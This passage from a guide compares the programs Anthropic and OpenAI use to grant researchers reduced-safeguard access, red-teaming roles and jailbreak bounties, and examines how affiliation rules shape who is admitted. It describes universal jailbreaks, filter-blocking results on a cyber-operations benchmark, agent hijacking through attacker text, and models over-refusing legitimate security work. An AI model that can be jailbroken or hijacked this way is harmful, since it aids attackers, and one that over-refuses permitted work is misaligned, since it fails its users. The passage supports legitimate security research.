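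Her university could apply, because Anthropic accepts universities as organizations. But Anthropic's evidence requirements for Red Team Access cover in-house red teams, testing firms and government teams, and an academic research group does not clearly belong to any of these categories. If the group applied as an in-house red team, it would need proof of the university's security program, such as a current ISO/IEC 27001 certificate or a paid bug bounty that has run for at least a year. It would also need to name its team and show that someone with authority over the target systems approves each test. Published research can count as evidence of the team's skill.

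The approval covers work on an organization's own systems, independent bug bounty research, and coordinated disclosure, in which a researcher reports a flaw privately so the maintainer can fix it. The analyst's open-source project could therefore qualify, but testing a client's software would require further approval. Some activities remain forbidden in every tier, including denial-of-service attacks, extortion and mass destruction of data.

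The login requirements could interrupt her experiments. An API key is a secret string that identifies her software to Anthropic, and under Defense Access she must replace it at least every seven days. From December 15, 2026, the tier no longer allows long-lived keys and requires phishing-resistant login. Software that runs unattended will then need short-lived credentials, so she should change her code before starting a long experiment. Red Team and Specialized applicants must also use devices their organization controls and run background checks on staff.

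Anthropic requires program members to let it store their data, and by default its staff can review conversations that its automated systems flag. A researcher with an undisclosed vulnerability should check that she may share it with Anthropic before putting it in a prompt. Organizations that already have an exemption for Fable or Mythos models can use the program internally without data retention. Anthropic also plans to let eligible organizations keep the data in cloud storage they control.

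According to an October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the company may refuse an organization if its main business isn't defensive or if Anthropic can't verify what it does. Anthropic also considers whether a government could compel the organization to hand over its access, and it is more cautious about organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days.

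Some organizations have to turn on access after they are approved. In the Claude Console, where organizations manage their API use, an administrator does this by assigning the program to a separate workspace. If an organization exceeds its limit on Red Team or Specialized users, every workspace loses access until the number is back within the limit. Administrators count toward the limit even if they do no security work.

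### What the cyber filters block

Anthropic tested the three levels of protection on Claude Opus 5.5 with CyScenarioBench, which measures whether a model can plan and carry out cyber operations with several stages. It made five attempts at each of ten challenges under each setting. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* gives these results:

| Access | Trials blocked at some point | Trials completed |
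|---|---|---|
| No verified access | 50 | 0 |
| Defense Access | 46 | 4 |
| Red Team Access | 0 | 34 |

Under Defense Access, all four trials that the filters let through succeeded, so the low success rate probably reflects the filters rather than the model's ability. Under Red Team Access, the filters blocked nothing, and the model itself failed 16 trials.

The model succeeded 67.6% of the time without any safeguards, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026). Anthropic uses that figure to represent Specialized Access. No whole number of successes in 50 trials gives exactly 67.6%, so Anthropic must have run a different number of trials or scored them differently. The success rate under Red Team Access was 68%, so the Red Team filters made no visible difference on this benchmark. They still block some work in real time, including deploying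 ransomware and testing high-risk safety systems.

Four successes in 50 independent trials would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 2% to 19%. These trials weren't fully independent, because each challenge had five attempts, and all four successes could have come from a single challenge.

Defense Access isn't meant for multistage attacks, so 46 blocked trials out of 50 is a reassuring result for someone worried about misuse. But the analyst wants to know how often the filters will interrupt legitimate malware analysis, which a benchmark of cyber operations doesn't measure. Anthropic warns that members may still run into blocks on permitted work while it refines the filters. The results also don't show how well the filters would work against a verified member who disguised an attack as routine defense.

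### OpenAI's individual and enterprise paths

OpenAI introduced Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, with automated identity checks for individuals and more permissive models for a limited set of organizations. On April 14, *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (OpenAI, 2026) announced that the program would grow to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams and add more tiers. Members of the highest tier could get GPT-5.4-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained to refuse legitimate security work less often and to help analyze compiled software without its source code.

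The program is now part of Daybreak, OpenAI's cybersecurity suite. On August 10 the company added two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026). Blue is for defensive work such as malware analysis, and Red is for authorized attacks and controlled vulnerability research. Individuals can apply only for the defensive tier, as at Anthropic, although OpenAI says a few may have Red access as an exception.

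An individual applicant must be at least 18, have an eligible paid plan and pass an identity check. She also needs a hardware security key, a small physical device for logging in. A passkey saved on her phone doesn't count. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reported that OpenAI had set a September 1 deadline for existing members to meet the key requirement. OpenAI later gave October 1 as the deadline. A member whose account no longer has a qualifying key can lose her approval and may have to repeat the identity check.

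Researchers may be unable to get verified individually with a university account. OpenAI requires individuals to use extra account security, which isn't available for accounts that an enterprise manages or whose email domain an organization has verified and claimed. A researcher with such an account would have to use a personal one or persuade her university to apply.

Individuals also have little recourse if verification fails. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, an applicant who had passed the identity check complained of being refused, and was told that the program did not support retries or appeals at the time. OpenAI now sometimes allows another attempt, but its support staff still can't override or explain a decision. The company has also admitted to a technical error in its verification process. It removed Blue access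 from the affected accounts and asked their owners to reapply.

Organizations apply through the API platform or through ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Any employee can start the application, but an administrator must submit it. After approval, the administrator enables Daybreak for particular users or API projects. An API project that uses Daybreak can't be the default project or serve customers. OpenAI doesn't include zero data retention (a guarantee that it won't store prompts and answers) with Daybreak, so organizations must request it separately.

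Even an approved user gets fewer refusals only on some models. This was the position in late November:

| OpenAI model | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Usually standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | Fewer refusals |
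| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | Separate approval needed |

The exception in the second row applies to Blue users whose organization also has Red approval. An independent researcher doesn't benefit from it, so the most recent models behave much the same for her as they do for the public.

Daybreak is also off by default in OpenAI's API. A researcher turns it on with a setting in each request, and GPT-6.1 Terra uses standard safeguards if she leaves the setting out. Someone who measures refusals should record the setting with every prompt, because otherwise a mistake in her code could look like a change in the model.

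### Biology

Anthropic has let selected users bypass some of its filters since at least May 2025. At that time, it vetted these users manually, checking that their organizations were legitimate, followed Anthropic's policies and had good information security.

The need for exceptions grew when Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with a very broad biology classifier. Anthropic argued that waiting for a more precise one would have delayed the model by weeks or months. It later consulted experts and rewrote the classifier's rules to exempt a wider range of harmless uses. Even so, in late August it was still blocking professional biology and drug development questions on Fable models and directing scientists to its Opus models.

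The Life Sciences Verification Program is for professionals who need Mythos-class models for life sciences work. Anthropic developed it with the US government and had enrolled the first participants by August 27. The program was still invite-only on September 5, according to IntuitionLabs' *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026), so a biologist without an invitation had to use another model or accept the blocks.

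Biologists who stay on Fable face a further problem with measurement. When the classifier catches a biology request to Fable 5.1, the system can pass it to Claude Opus 5 instead. Suppose a researcher tests Fable on 1,000 questions and the system reroutes 300 of them. If Fable answers 90% of its 700 correctly and Opus answers 80% of its 300, the combined score is

(630 + 240) / 1,000 = 87%.

That figure would be off by three points if reported as Fable's score, and by more if the rerouted questions were unusually hard. Anthropic discloses when it reroutes a request, so the researcher can separate the two sets of answers by recording which model produced each one.

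OpenAI lets institutions apply to use its ordinary models for biology with fewer restrictions. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires the applicant to be an organization with a research purpose that fits its mission. Approved uses can include vaccine development, computational biology, biosecurity research and supervised teaching. A lab that studies whether models give dangerous biological help might qualify under biosecurity research, but it should describe the dangerous questions in its application because the approval covers only the activities described there.

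The terms require the institution to name someone to monitor insider threats and to tell OpenAI within 24 hours of suspecting any misuse. If a third party claims damages over use that violated the terms, the institution must cover OpenAI's costs, unless it is a government body that can't legally accept such a clause. OpenAI can suspend access without a refund whenever it considers this necessary for security. A principal investigator probably can't accept these terms without the university's lawyers, so the application will take longer to reach OpenAI.

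In April, OpenAI introduced GPT-Rosalind, a life sciences model. A September 11 update to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) says that eligible organizations worldwide can get it through trusted access. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* explains that a subscription alone doesn't give researchers access.

### Limits set by the US government

A developer's approval may not be enough if the US government restricts the model. In the summer of 2026, the government temporarily used export controls to limit access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. HLTH (2026) reported on July 3 that Anthropic had restored access, and Turner's *Anthropic Expands Life Sciences Push With Claude Science* described Fable 5 as returning to global availability.

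Export controls can also apply inside the United States, where giving controlled technology to a foreign national can count as an export. A university that employs international students may need to check who is allowed to use a restricted model, even if the university itself has been approved. International students whose theses depend on such a model would be safer with a backup model.

Anthropic reviews every applicant for Specialized Access in depth with US officials, which is one reason it gives no target review time. Its program description doesn't specify whether those officials can veto an applicant. Existing Glasswing members move into the tier and don't need new approval for the models they already use.

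Some foreign organizations can get access. NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, reportedly received it when Anthropic extended Glasswing in June, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). Anthropic says it is working with the US government to make more US and foreign organizations eligible.

OpenAI also limits access by location. Daybreak isn't available in every region, and Yubico's *OpenAI mandates hardware-backed passkeys for Trusted Access Cyber members* reported that OpenAI was tightening access for high-risk entities and jurisdictions. Yubico sells security keys, so it has an interest in the hardware requirement, but less of one in these access restrictions.

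### Wide or narrow release

In April, OpenAI argued for wide access. It said defenders shouldn't have to wait, because attackers were already experimenting with AI and existing models could already find vulnerabilities. The same capability can help either side, so the risk depends on the user as well as the model. OpenAI therefore wanted to verify people by objective and increasingly automated methods, and it objected to having a company "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves".

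The weakness in this argument is that an identity check doesn't establish what an applicant intends to do. A hardware key makes her account harder to steal but doesn't stop her from misusing it. OpenAI was cautious with GPT-5.4-Cyber, which it first gave only to vetted security vendors, organizations and researchers. In August it acknowledged that models with reduced safeguards carry extra risks from misuse or misalignment, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*, though it still thought defenders should have broad access. Its criteria also leave room for judgment. One is the applicant's ability to strengthen the wider cybersecurity ecosystem, which is much harder to assess objectively than her identity.

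Anthropic began with a much smaller group of about 50 participants in Glasswing, and 150 more joined in June. A narrow release gives the people who maintain critical software a chance to find and fix flaws before attackers have similar tools. By July, participants had found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities. Anthropic had found another 5,500 in open-source software by October, and more than 33,000 of the combined total had been rated critical or high.

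That is a lot of vulnerabilities, but the figures don't show whether the release should have been narrow. They come from 33 reports by partners who classified their findings in different ways, and fewer than half disclosed how many flaws they had patched. An unpatched flaw is still dangerous, even if its owner knows about it. We also can't compare these results with those of a wider release, which might have let more defenders find flaws but also given more attackers the same help.

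The October expansion closed much of the gap for defensive work. Individual researchers can now apply to use Mythos with adjusted safeguards, which only selected organizations could do before. On the newest models, Anthropic may even be more generous to individuals than OpenAI, which keeps standard safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra for Blue users. But Anthropic's adjusted safeguards still blocked most of the multistage operations, so it is hard to be sure without a common test.

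For offensive work, both companies generally require an approved organization. Anthropic remains more restrictive at its highest level of access, where it limits each organization to 25 users and involves the US government in every review. In practice, the openness of both programs depends largely on how many applicants they reject, and neither company publishes that number on its program page.

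## Joining red-teaming networks, early access and bug bounties

Developers sometimes invite outsiders to attack their models. A researcher who joins such a program is allowed to attack the model within the program's rules, and she may be paid. In exchange, the developer usually decides which model she tests, what counts as a finding and how much she may publish.

Most of these programs are meant for finding new weaknesses, so they are a poor fit for the student's jailbreak study. She might still join one for the money, or to meet someone at the company who could later help her get an exemption.

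### OpenAI's Red Teaming Network

OpenAI has used outside testers since it launched the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022. At first it recruited them for one launch at a time. In September 2023, it invited experts to apply for the Red Teaming Network, whose members it could call on at any stage of a model's development (SiliconANGLE, 2023).

OpenAI listed 26 fields of interest, from chemistry to child safety. It looked for expertise in a relevant field, fluency in more than one language and no conflicts of interest, and it prioritized geographic diversity. Applicants didn't need technical ability or experience with language models.

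Members of OpenAI's red-teaming network might work as little as five hours a year. OpenAI pays them for their time on a project but did not publish a rate. It picks testers separately for each project and tries to bring in new perspectives, so testing one model doesn't guarantee an invitation to test the next. They work under an NDA, and a project may stay confidential indefinitely, though they can still publish their other research.

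Applications to OpenAI's red-teaming network closed on December 1, 2023. OpenAI said at the time that it might hold further rounds, but the network's page still listed applications as closed on November 19, 2026, so researchers can't count on joining it.

### How OpenAI runs a red-teaming campaign

*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how the company plans its tests. Staff first ask what harm might come from the model, who would cause it and who would suffer it. They generally set the initial priorities because they have seen the early results and know which abilities to expect. Outside testers can then refine or broaden the list.

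OpenAI recruits red teamers based on its testing priorities. For GPT-4, it wanted people who could test scientific knowledge, cybersecurity and autonomous behavior. For DALL-E 3, it placed more weight on experience with misinformation and bias in images. The campaign for o1, an early reasoning model, covered jailbreaks, attack planning, the natural sciences and AI research, according to OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024).

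OpenAI also chooses which version of the model the testers get:

| Version | What testers can learn | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Early, without safeguards | What the model can do before OpenAI adds protections | Harder to use, and may not show its full abilities |
| Early, with some safeguards | Whether the model's own refusals work | Less protected than the released product |
| Early, with model and system safeguards | Whether refusals and some filters work together | May lack monitoring and account enforcement |
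| Released product | How well the whole system resists attacks | The public already has access |

Suppose the student found a 20% jailbreak rate on an early version and OpenAI then added filters. Her figure would no longer describe the product, although OpenAI could reuse her prompts to test the filters.

Testers record each prompt and answer, the type of harm, and how serious they think it is. Staff then check whether an existing policy covers the answer. If none does, they may write a new policy or change how they want the model to behave. Testers of GPT-4o, for example, found that its voice feature sometimes imitated the user's voice by accident. OpenAI used the testing data to develop protections and an evaluation that detects when the model departs from its assigned voice.

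OpenAI turns some findings into automated tests. With DALL-E 3, testers found gaps in the protections against misleading, sexual and self-harm images. OpenAI used some of their prompts as examples and had GPT-4 write more like them. A classifier based on GPT-4 then checked whether the language model that passes requests to DALL-E 3 had refused each forbidden prompt or rewritten it sufficiently.

The company can repeat a test like this with little effort after every update. But if GPT-4 expands 20 human prompts into 1,000, the test still reflects only 20 ideas, so a model could pass it and still be vulnerable to a method no tester tried. Ahmad and colleagues also point out that testers need more expertise to judge dangerous answers as models become more capable.

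They also warn that thinking like an attacker and reading harmful material can cause psychological harm. They recommend fair pay, informed consent and mental health resources. In its call for network members, OpenAI promised pay but did not mention mental health support, so an invited tester should ask about it before accepting.

### Experts who score a model's usefulness

OpenAI also hires experts to judge how much a model would help with a dangerous task, rather than to try to break its safeguards. For ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, OpenAI gave biology specialists a helpful-only model, which doesn't refuse harmful requests, and asked them to work through their own scenarios. They scored how much its guidance could help an expert like themselves compared with a novice.

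OpenAI wanted to know whether the model could bring a motivated novice much closer to completing the task. The panel could identify where the model gave useful step-by-step help and where it only summarized. But the scores are experts' estimates, and experts may forget which steps beginners find hard.

OpenAI offers compensation to all of its outside assessors and promises that no payment depends on their results, so an expert who concludes that the model is useless for the task can still be paid. Someone who spends the same time on a bug bounty without finding anything usually isn't paid.

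### Early access for safety researchers

OpenAI accepted early-access applications for three weeks over the holidays, from December 20, 2024, to January 10, 2025. The form asked applicants about their research focus, earlier papers and code, and whether they wanted to test o3 or o3-mini, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI confirms new frontier models o3 and o3-mini*.

OpenAI suggested that researchers build new evaluations or give controlled demonstrations of serious harm. It preferred demonstrations that widely used models couldn't produce, so applicants would have needed to compare the new model with older ones. The student could have proposed an evaluation of jailbreak resistance, but the special terms did not explicitly exempt her from the usage policy.

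As written, OpenAI's early-access terms gave researchers more freedom than its Red Teaming Network. Participants did not have to give OpenAI feedback, whereas red teamers have to document their findings. The early-access terms contained no confidentiality clause, although OpenAI's general business terms also applied.

However, OpenAI could review their prompts and withdraw their access without notice. If it had withdrawn access halfway through the student's study, she might have had to finish on the released model, which could have behaved differently. OpenAI also prohibited training other models on the outputs.

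### Anthropic's bounties

Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (August 2024) reported that no tech company had a formal process for paying independent security researchers who found safety flaws in chatbot outputs. This seems to overlook Anthropic's existing invite-only program, which already rewarded people for finding safety issues in its released models.

Anthropic was expanding that program to test safeguards it had not yet released. It offered up to $15,000 for a new universal jailbreak, one that works across a wide range of requests. Anthropic raised the maximum to $25,000 for a later round on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, announced in *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*. The program is now continuous, and the maximum is $35,000 under the terms dated March 16, 2026.

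Anyone can apply, and Anthropic reviews applications as they arrive. Anthropic rewards only universal jailbreaks that produce specific, harmful information in response to the program's biological questions. It pays on a sliding scale, using an internal rubric for detail and accuracy, and decides at its "sole criteria and discretion" which jailbreaks reveal enough to interest it.

A participant who disagrees with the decision has little recourse, because the terms don't describe an appeal. The confidentiality rules also prevent her from asking an outside biologist whether the jailbreak's answers deserved a higher grade. She may tell people that the program exists and that she takes part, but she must keep the jailbreak confidential even after Anthropic has fixed it. Anthropic may publish whatever she submits. In the separate bounty for technical flaws, Anthropic supports researchers' right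 to disclose vulnerabilities publicly.

When Anthropic restored access to Claude Fable 5 in the summer of 2026, it started a HackerOne program where security researchers can submit cyber jailbreaks they find in the model for review. The announcement didn't mention a reward. Anthropic also proposed rating the severity of jailbreaks from 0 to 4, based on how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily an attacker could turn it into a working attack, and how easily they could discover it.

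The same behavior can be rated very differently over time. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find Log4Shell before any other tool could detect it would have been severe. Today it would be rated zero because every scanner detects the flaw. Researchers should therefore test existing tools on the same task before reporting a jailbreak.

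Publication can also raise the rating, because a public technique gets the full score for discoverability, while one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential can get zero. This makes sense as a measure of immediate danger, but the rating then reflects more than how weak the safeguard was.

### OpenAI's bounties

OpenAI started its biology bounties in July 2025 with ChatGPT Agent. It offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that got the model to answer all ten test questions, and $10,000 to the first team that did this with several prompts (OpenAI, 2025). It offered the same prizes for GPT-5 (OpenAI, 2025). Applications for the GPT-5.5 round opened on April 23, 2026. That round had five questions and again offered $25,000 for the first complete success (OpenAI, *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, 2026).

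On July 9, OpenAI (2026) turned the GPT-5.5 round into a continuous private program, raised the reward to $50,000 and added GPT-5.6. Researchers apply with their name, affiliation and experience, and sign an NDA if accepted. In the earlier rounds, the NDA covered every prompt, answer, finding and message, so the student could have won $25,000 but been unable to describe her method in her thesis.

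OpenAI (2026) launched its Safety Bug Bounty on March 25. The program is public but excludes jailbreaks. It mainly covers agents, which are AI systems that can act for a user, for instance by browsing the web. Researchers can report, for example, that an attacker's text can make someone else's agent leak private information or do something harmful. They can also report leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information and ways to evade account suspensions.

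To qualify, an attack that hijacks an agent must work at least half the time, but OpenAI's announcement doesn't specify how many attempts a researcher needs to show this. In 20 attempts, an attack with a true success rate of 45% has about a 41% chance of succeeding ten or more times. A researcher could therefore qualify by luck, while someone with a slightly better attack could miss the threshold. Even an attack that works 45% of the time would be serious in a widely used product.

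| Program | Entry | What counts as a finding | What participants may disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Red Teaming Network | Closed | Depends on the project | Limited by an NDA |
| OpenAI early access, 2024 | Closed | No required finding | No specific ban in the early-access terms |
| Anthropic Model Safety Bug Bounty | By application | Universal jailbreak that gives detailed biological answers | Their participation; anything else needs consent |
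| Anthropic cyber jailbreak program | Security researchers can submit | Cyber jailbreak in Fable 5 | Not specified in the announcement |
| OpenAI Bio Bounty | By application | Universal jailbreak that passes the biology challenge | Limited by an NDA |
| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty | Public | Hijacked agents, leaks and account evasion | Set by the security bounty's rules |

The last entry follows from SecurityWeek's report that the program uses the same rules as OpenAI's security bounty, with several additions.

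OpenAI's 2025 contest on gpt-oss, which had a $500,000 prize pool, was much more open. Because gpt-oss has published weights, entrants could test it on their own hardware without waiting for OpenAI to give them an account or a special version, and they could continue after the contest ended. A contest like this can attract many more testers, but it can't show how well the private filters around ChatGPT work.

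### Chances of payment and limits on the findings

Most bounty hunters will probably earn nothing. In February 2025, a challenge to jailbreak a demonstration version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet drew 339 participants, who had more than 300,000 chats with the model, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. Four teams shared $55,000, and the other participants received nothing.

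The student can make a similar estimate before she applies. If she thinks she has a 2% chance of winning OpenAI's $50,000 and expects to spend 100 hours trying, the bounty is worth

0.02 × $50,000 / 100 = $10 an hour

on average. Paid red teaming would be a safer source of income if she could get it.

The February challenge showed that determined people could get past that version of the safeguards, but the number of winners doesn't measure how often an ordinary jailbreak would succeed. Participants chose their own methods, learned from their failures and had a reason to focus on universal jailbreaks. An unclaimed bounty would also be hard to interpret, because the safeguards might be strong or skilled people might have declined to work for $10 an hour.

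The sponsor's choice of topic can also hide weaknesses. A jailbreak that works on everything except the biology questions would be a serious discovery but would earn nothing from either company's biology program. The developers have good reason to concentrate on biological weapons, where a single failure could do enormous harm, but a good result there doesn't show how well the safeguards work against fraud, harassment or self-harm.

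Deadlines create similar gaps. OpenAI stopped accepting findings on GPT-5.5 on July 27, 2026, about three months after it opened applications. Someone who found a jailbreak the next day would have had to show that it worked on GPT-5.6 to qualify. Testing for the GPT-5 bounty began on September 16, 2025, after the model's release, so the findings could lead to fixes but couldn't inform the decision to release the model.

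Ahmad and colleagues argue that red teaming should be paired with "externally specified thresholds" and with accountability for the risks that testers discover. A threshold might require a developer to delay a model's release if testers found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic's bounty terms contain no such threshold and no deadline for fixing what participants report.

Ahmad and colleagues also worry that early access can give testers an unfair advantage in their research or business. OpenAI's preference for people without conflicts of interest could reduce this problem, but the experts who know most about a risk often study it for a living.

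If the student joins Anthropic's bounty, she must keep details of the classifiers confidential. If she later discovers the same details in her own study, she might have trouble proving that she didn't learn them in the program. She would be safer if she completed her authorized study before joining and kept dated records of her prompts and results.

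## How selection favors affiliated researchers

Suppose the student graduates and continues her jailbreak study alone, with the same skills and code. She can still buy API access, but some programs that would have considered her application while she was at a university will no longer accept it.

### Rules, contacts and burdens

The table shows which programs an unaffiliated person can enter and what each one mainly looks for.

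| Program | Open to her? | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic research credits | Yes | Topic |
| OpenAI research credits | No | Affiliation |
| Google research credits | No | Affiliation |
| Anthropic AI for Science | Yes | Project |
| Anthropic jailbreak approval | Yes | Contact |
| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty | Yes | Finding |
| Anthropic Defense Access | Yes | Record |
| Anthropic Red Team Access | No | Organization |
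| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Yes | Identity |
| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Rarely | Organization |
| OpenAI biology access | No | Institution |

The strictest eligibility rules don't always apply to the most dangerous access. OpenAI requires researchers to have an affiliation to get $1,000 of credit for models that anyone in a supported country can pay to use. Yet its models refuse individuals less often on some cyber work if they pass an identity check and use a security key.

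OpenAI's credit program also conflicts with its own aims, because it seeks researchers with few resources but accepts only people who have an institution. A lecturer at a small college with no research budget meets both conditions. The graduate has even fewer resources but can't apply on her own. She might qualify through a nonprofit or an "other research organization", a term OpenAI doesn't define in its program FAQ. If she and a friend set up an institute with a website, the reviewers would have to decide whether it was legitimate.

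Rules about supported countries work differently, because they exclude a professor as well as an independent researcher.

Informal barriers are harder to document. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, reported a "strong impression" among researchers that knowing OpenAI employees made it easier to enter the company's programs. Researchers without connections might never hear back. Longpre and colleagues themselves emailed an OpenAI address for papers to ask about research exemptions and received no response.

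This is fairly weak evidence of favoritism. It comes from informal discussions among the authors and their colleagues, nearly all of whom worked at universities, and the authors were arguing for a reform. As the paper acknowledges, a company may also have left applications unanswered because it had too many to read. But the authors point out that their sample leaves out people who gave up on safety research or never had access. Those people may have had worse experiences.

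Some researchers exclude themselves. In a talk on the paper, Longpre (2024) contrasted researchers who have connections to elite labs with "less elite" ones, who fear losing their accounts or their chance of a job at the company they test. Annoying a developer is probably less risky for a tenured professor than for a recent graduate looking for work.

Organizations also seek access through personal contact. After Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, organizations spent two months lobbying the company for access, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). A bank can assign an employee to do this, but the graduate would have to do it herself and may not know whom to contact.

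If a developer chooses testers based on their previous research, those testers get early access, which helps them produce the research that qualifies them for the next round. Ahmad and colleagues call part of this problem "picking early winners".

Even when the same rules apply to everyone, an individual may find them harder to meet. A university has lawyers who can read an NDA, but a graduate working alone who hired one for three hours at $400 an hour would pay $1,200, more than the usual research grant. She also has no salary while she waits for OpenAI's quarterly review, and no IT department to set up the security controls for verified access.

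A suspension also does more harm to an unaffiliated researcher, who might have to stop working because of a loss that an institution could absorb. Longpre and colleagues describe an artist who found that the image generator Midjourney had a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney repeatedly suspended the artist's account without warning. Suspensions without refunds can quickly cost a researcher hundreds of dollars, and opening a new account is hard if the company has blocked the old credit card and email address.

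### Who the developers chose

OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, a document describing the model's risks and the tests OpenAI carried out, gives the most candid account of selection. OpenAI began recruiting outside testers for GPT-4 in August 2022 and worked with more than 50 experts. It approached researchers and industry professionals and chose them for their previous research or experience in particular areas of risk.

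OpenAI acknowledged that its selection of testers favored people with certain educational and professional backgrounds, such as significant higher education or industry experience. The testers also typically had ties to English-speaking, Western countries such as the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom. OpenAI thought the selection had probably affected how testers interpreted some risks and how they probed the model's politics, values and default behavior. It also thought its way of finding testers probably gave priority to risks that academics and AI companies already had in mind.

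OpenAI defined expertise broadly enough to include "lived experiences", and it did not say that it had excluded unaffiliated people. It gave no count of testers by country, degree or employer, so we know the direction of the bias but not its size.

The choice of testers matters because different testers ask different questions. The Financial Times (2023) reported that Roya Pakzad, a technology and human rights researcher on the GPT-4 team, tested the model in English and Farsi for gender, racial and religious bias, including in its answers about head coverings. A team of English-speaking chemists probably wouldn't think to run those tests.

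After GPT-4's release, outside researchers found that people could jailbreak it by writing in languages with little training data. This finding fits OpenAI's warning about English-speaking testers, but it is poor evidence against affiliation rules because at least one of the researchers was at Brown University. A developer can recruit from many more countries and still choose only people with institutional jobs.

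OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that more than 100 outside testers spoke a total of 45 languages and had geographic backgrounds in 29 countries. This looks like an improvement on GPT-4, though the group could still be very uneven. OpenAI could report 29 countries even if 72 of 100 testers were American and the other 28 each came from a different country. Someone born in Kenya who now works at Stanford might also count as having a Kenyan background.

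Only ten people took part in the first phase of testing, which used early versions of GPT-4o, compared with 65 in each of the last two phases. Those ten had the first chance to identify problems, but they are unlikely to have covered close to 29 countries.

The system card also lists 26 fields in which testers reported expertise, from anthropology to steganography (hiding messages inside other content). The same fields appear in the same order in OpenAI's 2023 call for its Red Teaming Network. OpenAI may have copied the options from its application form, in which case the list is little evidence of how many testers worked in each field. The list also doesn't break testers down by affiliation.

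Anthropic has given some of its rarest access to institutions. Project Glasswing's first partners included Amazon Web Services, and its expansion reached organizations in 15 countries, CyberScoop reported. In another pilot, Anthropic let three outside research institutions design and run their own studies of how people use Claude. Starting with institutions may make sense when a model is dangerous or the data is private, but it leaves unaffiliated graduates with only the published results.

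Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic publishes acceptance rates on its program pages. Even if they did, the rates would be hard to interpret. If a program accepted 30% of affiliated applicants and 10% of unaffiliated ones, the reviewers might have been biased, or the affiliated applicants might have had more help with their proposals. A developer could test for reviewer bias by hiding affiliations from half of its reviewers and comparing the two groups' scores. This test would still miss people who read the eligibility rules and didn't apply.

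### The case for requiring an affiliation

Affiliation rules help developers verify applicants and respond to problems. OpenAI checks both the applicant and the institution to prevent fraud, and a university email address is much quicker to verify than an unknown applicant's reasons for requesting free credit. An institution also gives the developer someone to contact if the work goes wrong. A supervisor can explain or stop a suspicious experiment, and a university can discipline a student who lied about her project.

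Even critics of the current programs accept some of this argument. Longpre and colleagues sketched a system in which researchers register their plans in advance, including the sensitive topics they will test. If the developer later flagged an account, it would check the work against the plan and ask whether the researcher belonged to a recognized institution. In a disputed case, it could ask the researcher's department head whether the university stood by the work. Longpre and colleagues thought this would probably rule out the vast majority of malicious actors. They wanted the developer to agree in advance on a list of acceptable institutions that included research nonprofits as well as universities.

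But how many genuine researchers would such a rule exclude? Here is an invented example. Of 1,000 applicants, 10 intend to misuse the access and 200 are genuine but unaffiliated. The other 790 are genuine and affiliated. An affiliation rule stops 8 of the 10 misusers and all 200 unaffiliated researchers, so it excludes

200 / 8 = 25

genuine researchers for each misuser it stops. The share of misusers among the people who pass falls from 1% to about 0.25%, which sounds impressive. But 96% of the people the rule rejects are genuine.

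Whether this is worthwhile depends on what a misuser could do. If *h* is the harm from admitting one misuser and *v* is the value of one genuine researcher's access, the rule does more good than harm when

8*h* > 200*v*, or *h* > 25*v*.

For a model that can carry out cyberattacks, *h* could easily be large enough, because the harm from one successful attack on a hospital might outweigh the work of 25 or even 2,500 researchers.

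That case is much harder to make for research credits. The eight rejected misusers could still pay for ordinary accounts, so the rule doesn't stop them from using the model. At $1,000 per grant, rejecting them saves the developer at most $8,000. The loss to genuine researchers may also be smaller than it looks, because a program with money for only 100 grants would have to reject most of them anyway. In that case the rule mainly affects who gets the money, and it excludes unaffiliated applicants before anyone reads their proposals.

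The developer should also compare the rule with other checks, since it could drop the rule without admitting everyone. Suppose it instead asked the 208 unaffiliated applicants for a referee, and this stopped 6 of the 8 misusers among them but also rejected 40 of the 200 genuine researchers.

| Invented policy | Misusers admitted | Genuine researchers rejected | Rejected per misuser stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
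| No check | 10 | 0 | Not applicable |
| Affiliation rule | 2 | 200 | 25 |
| Referee for the unaffiliated | 4 | 40 | 6.7 |

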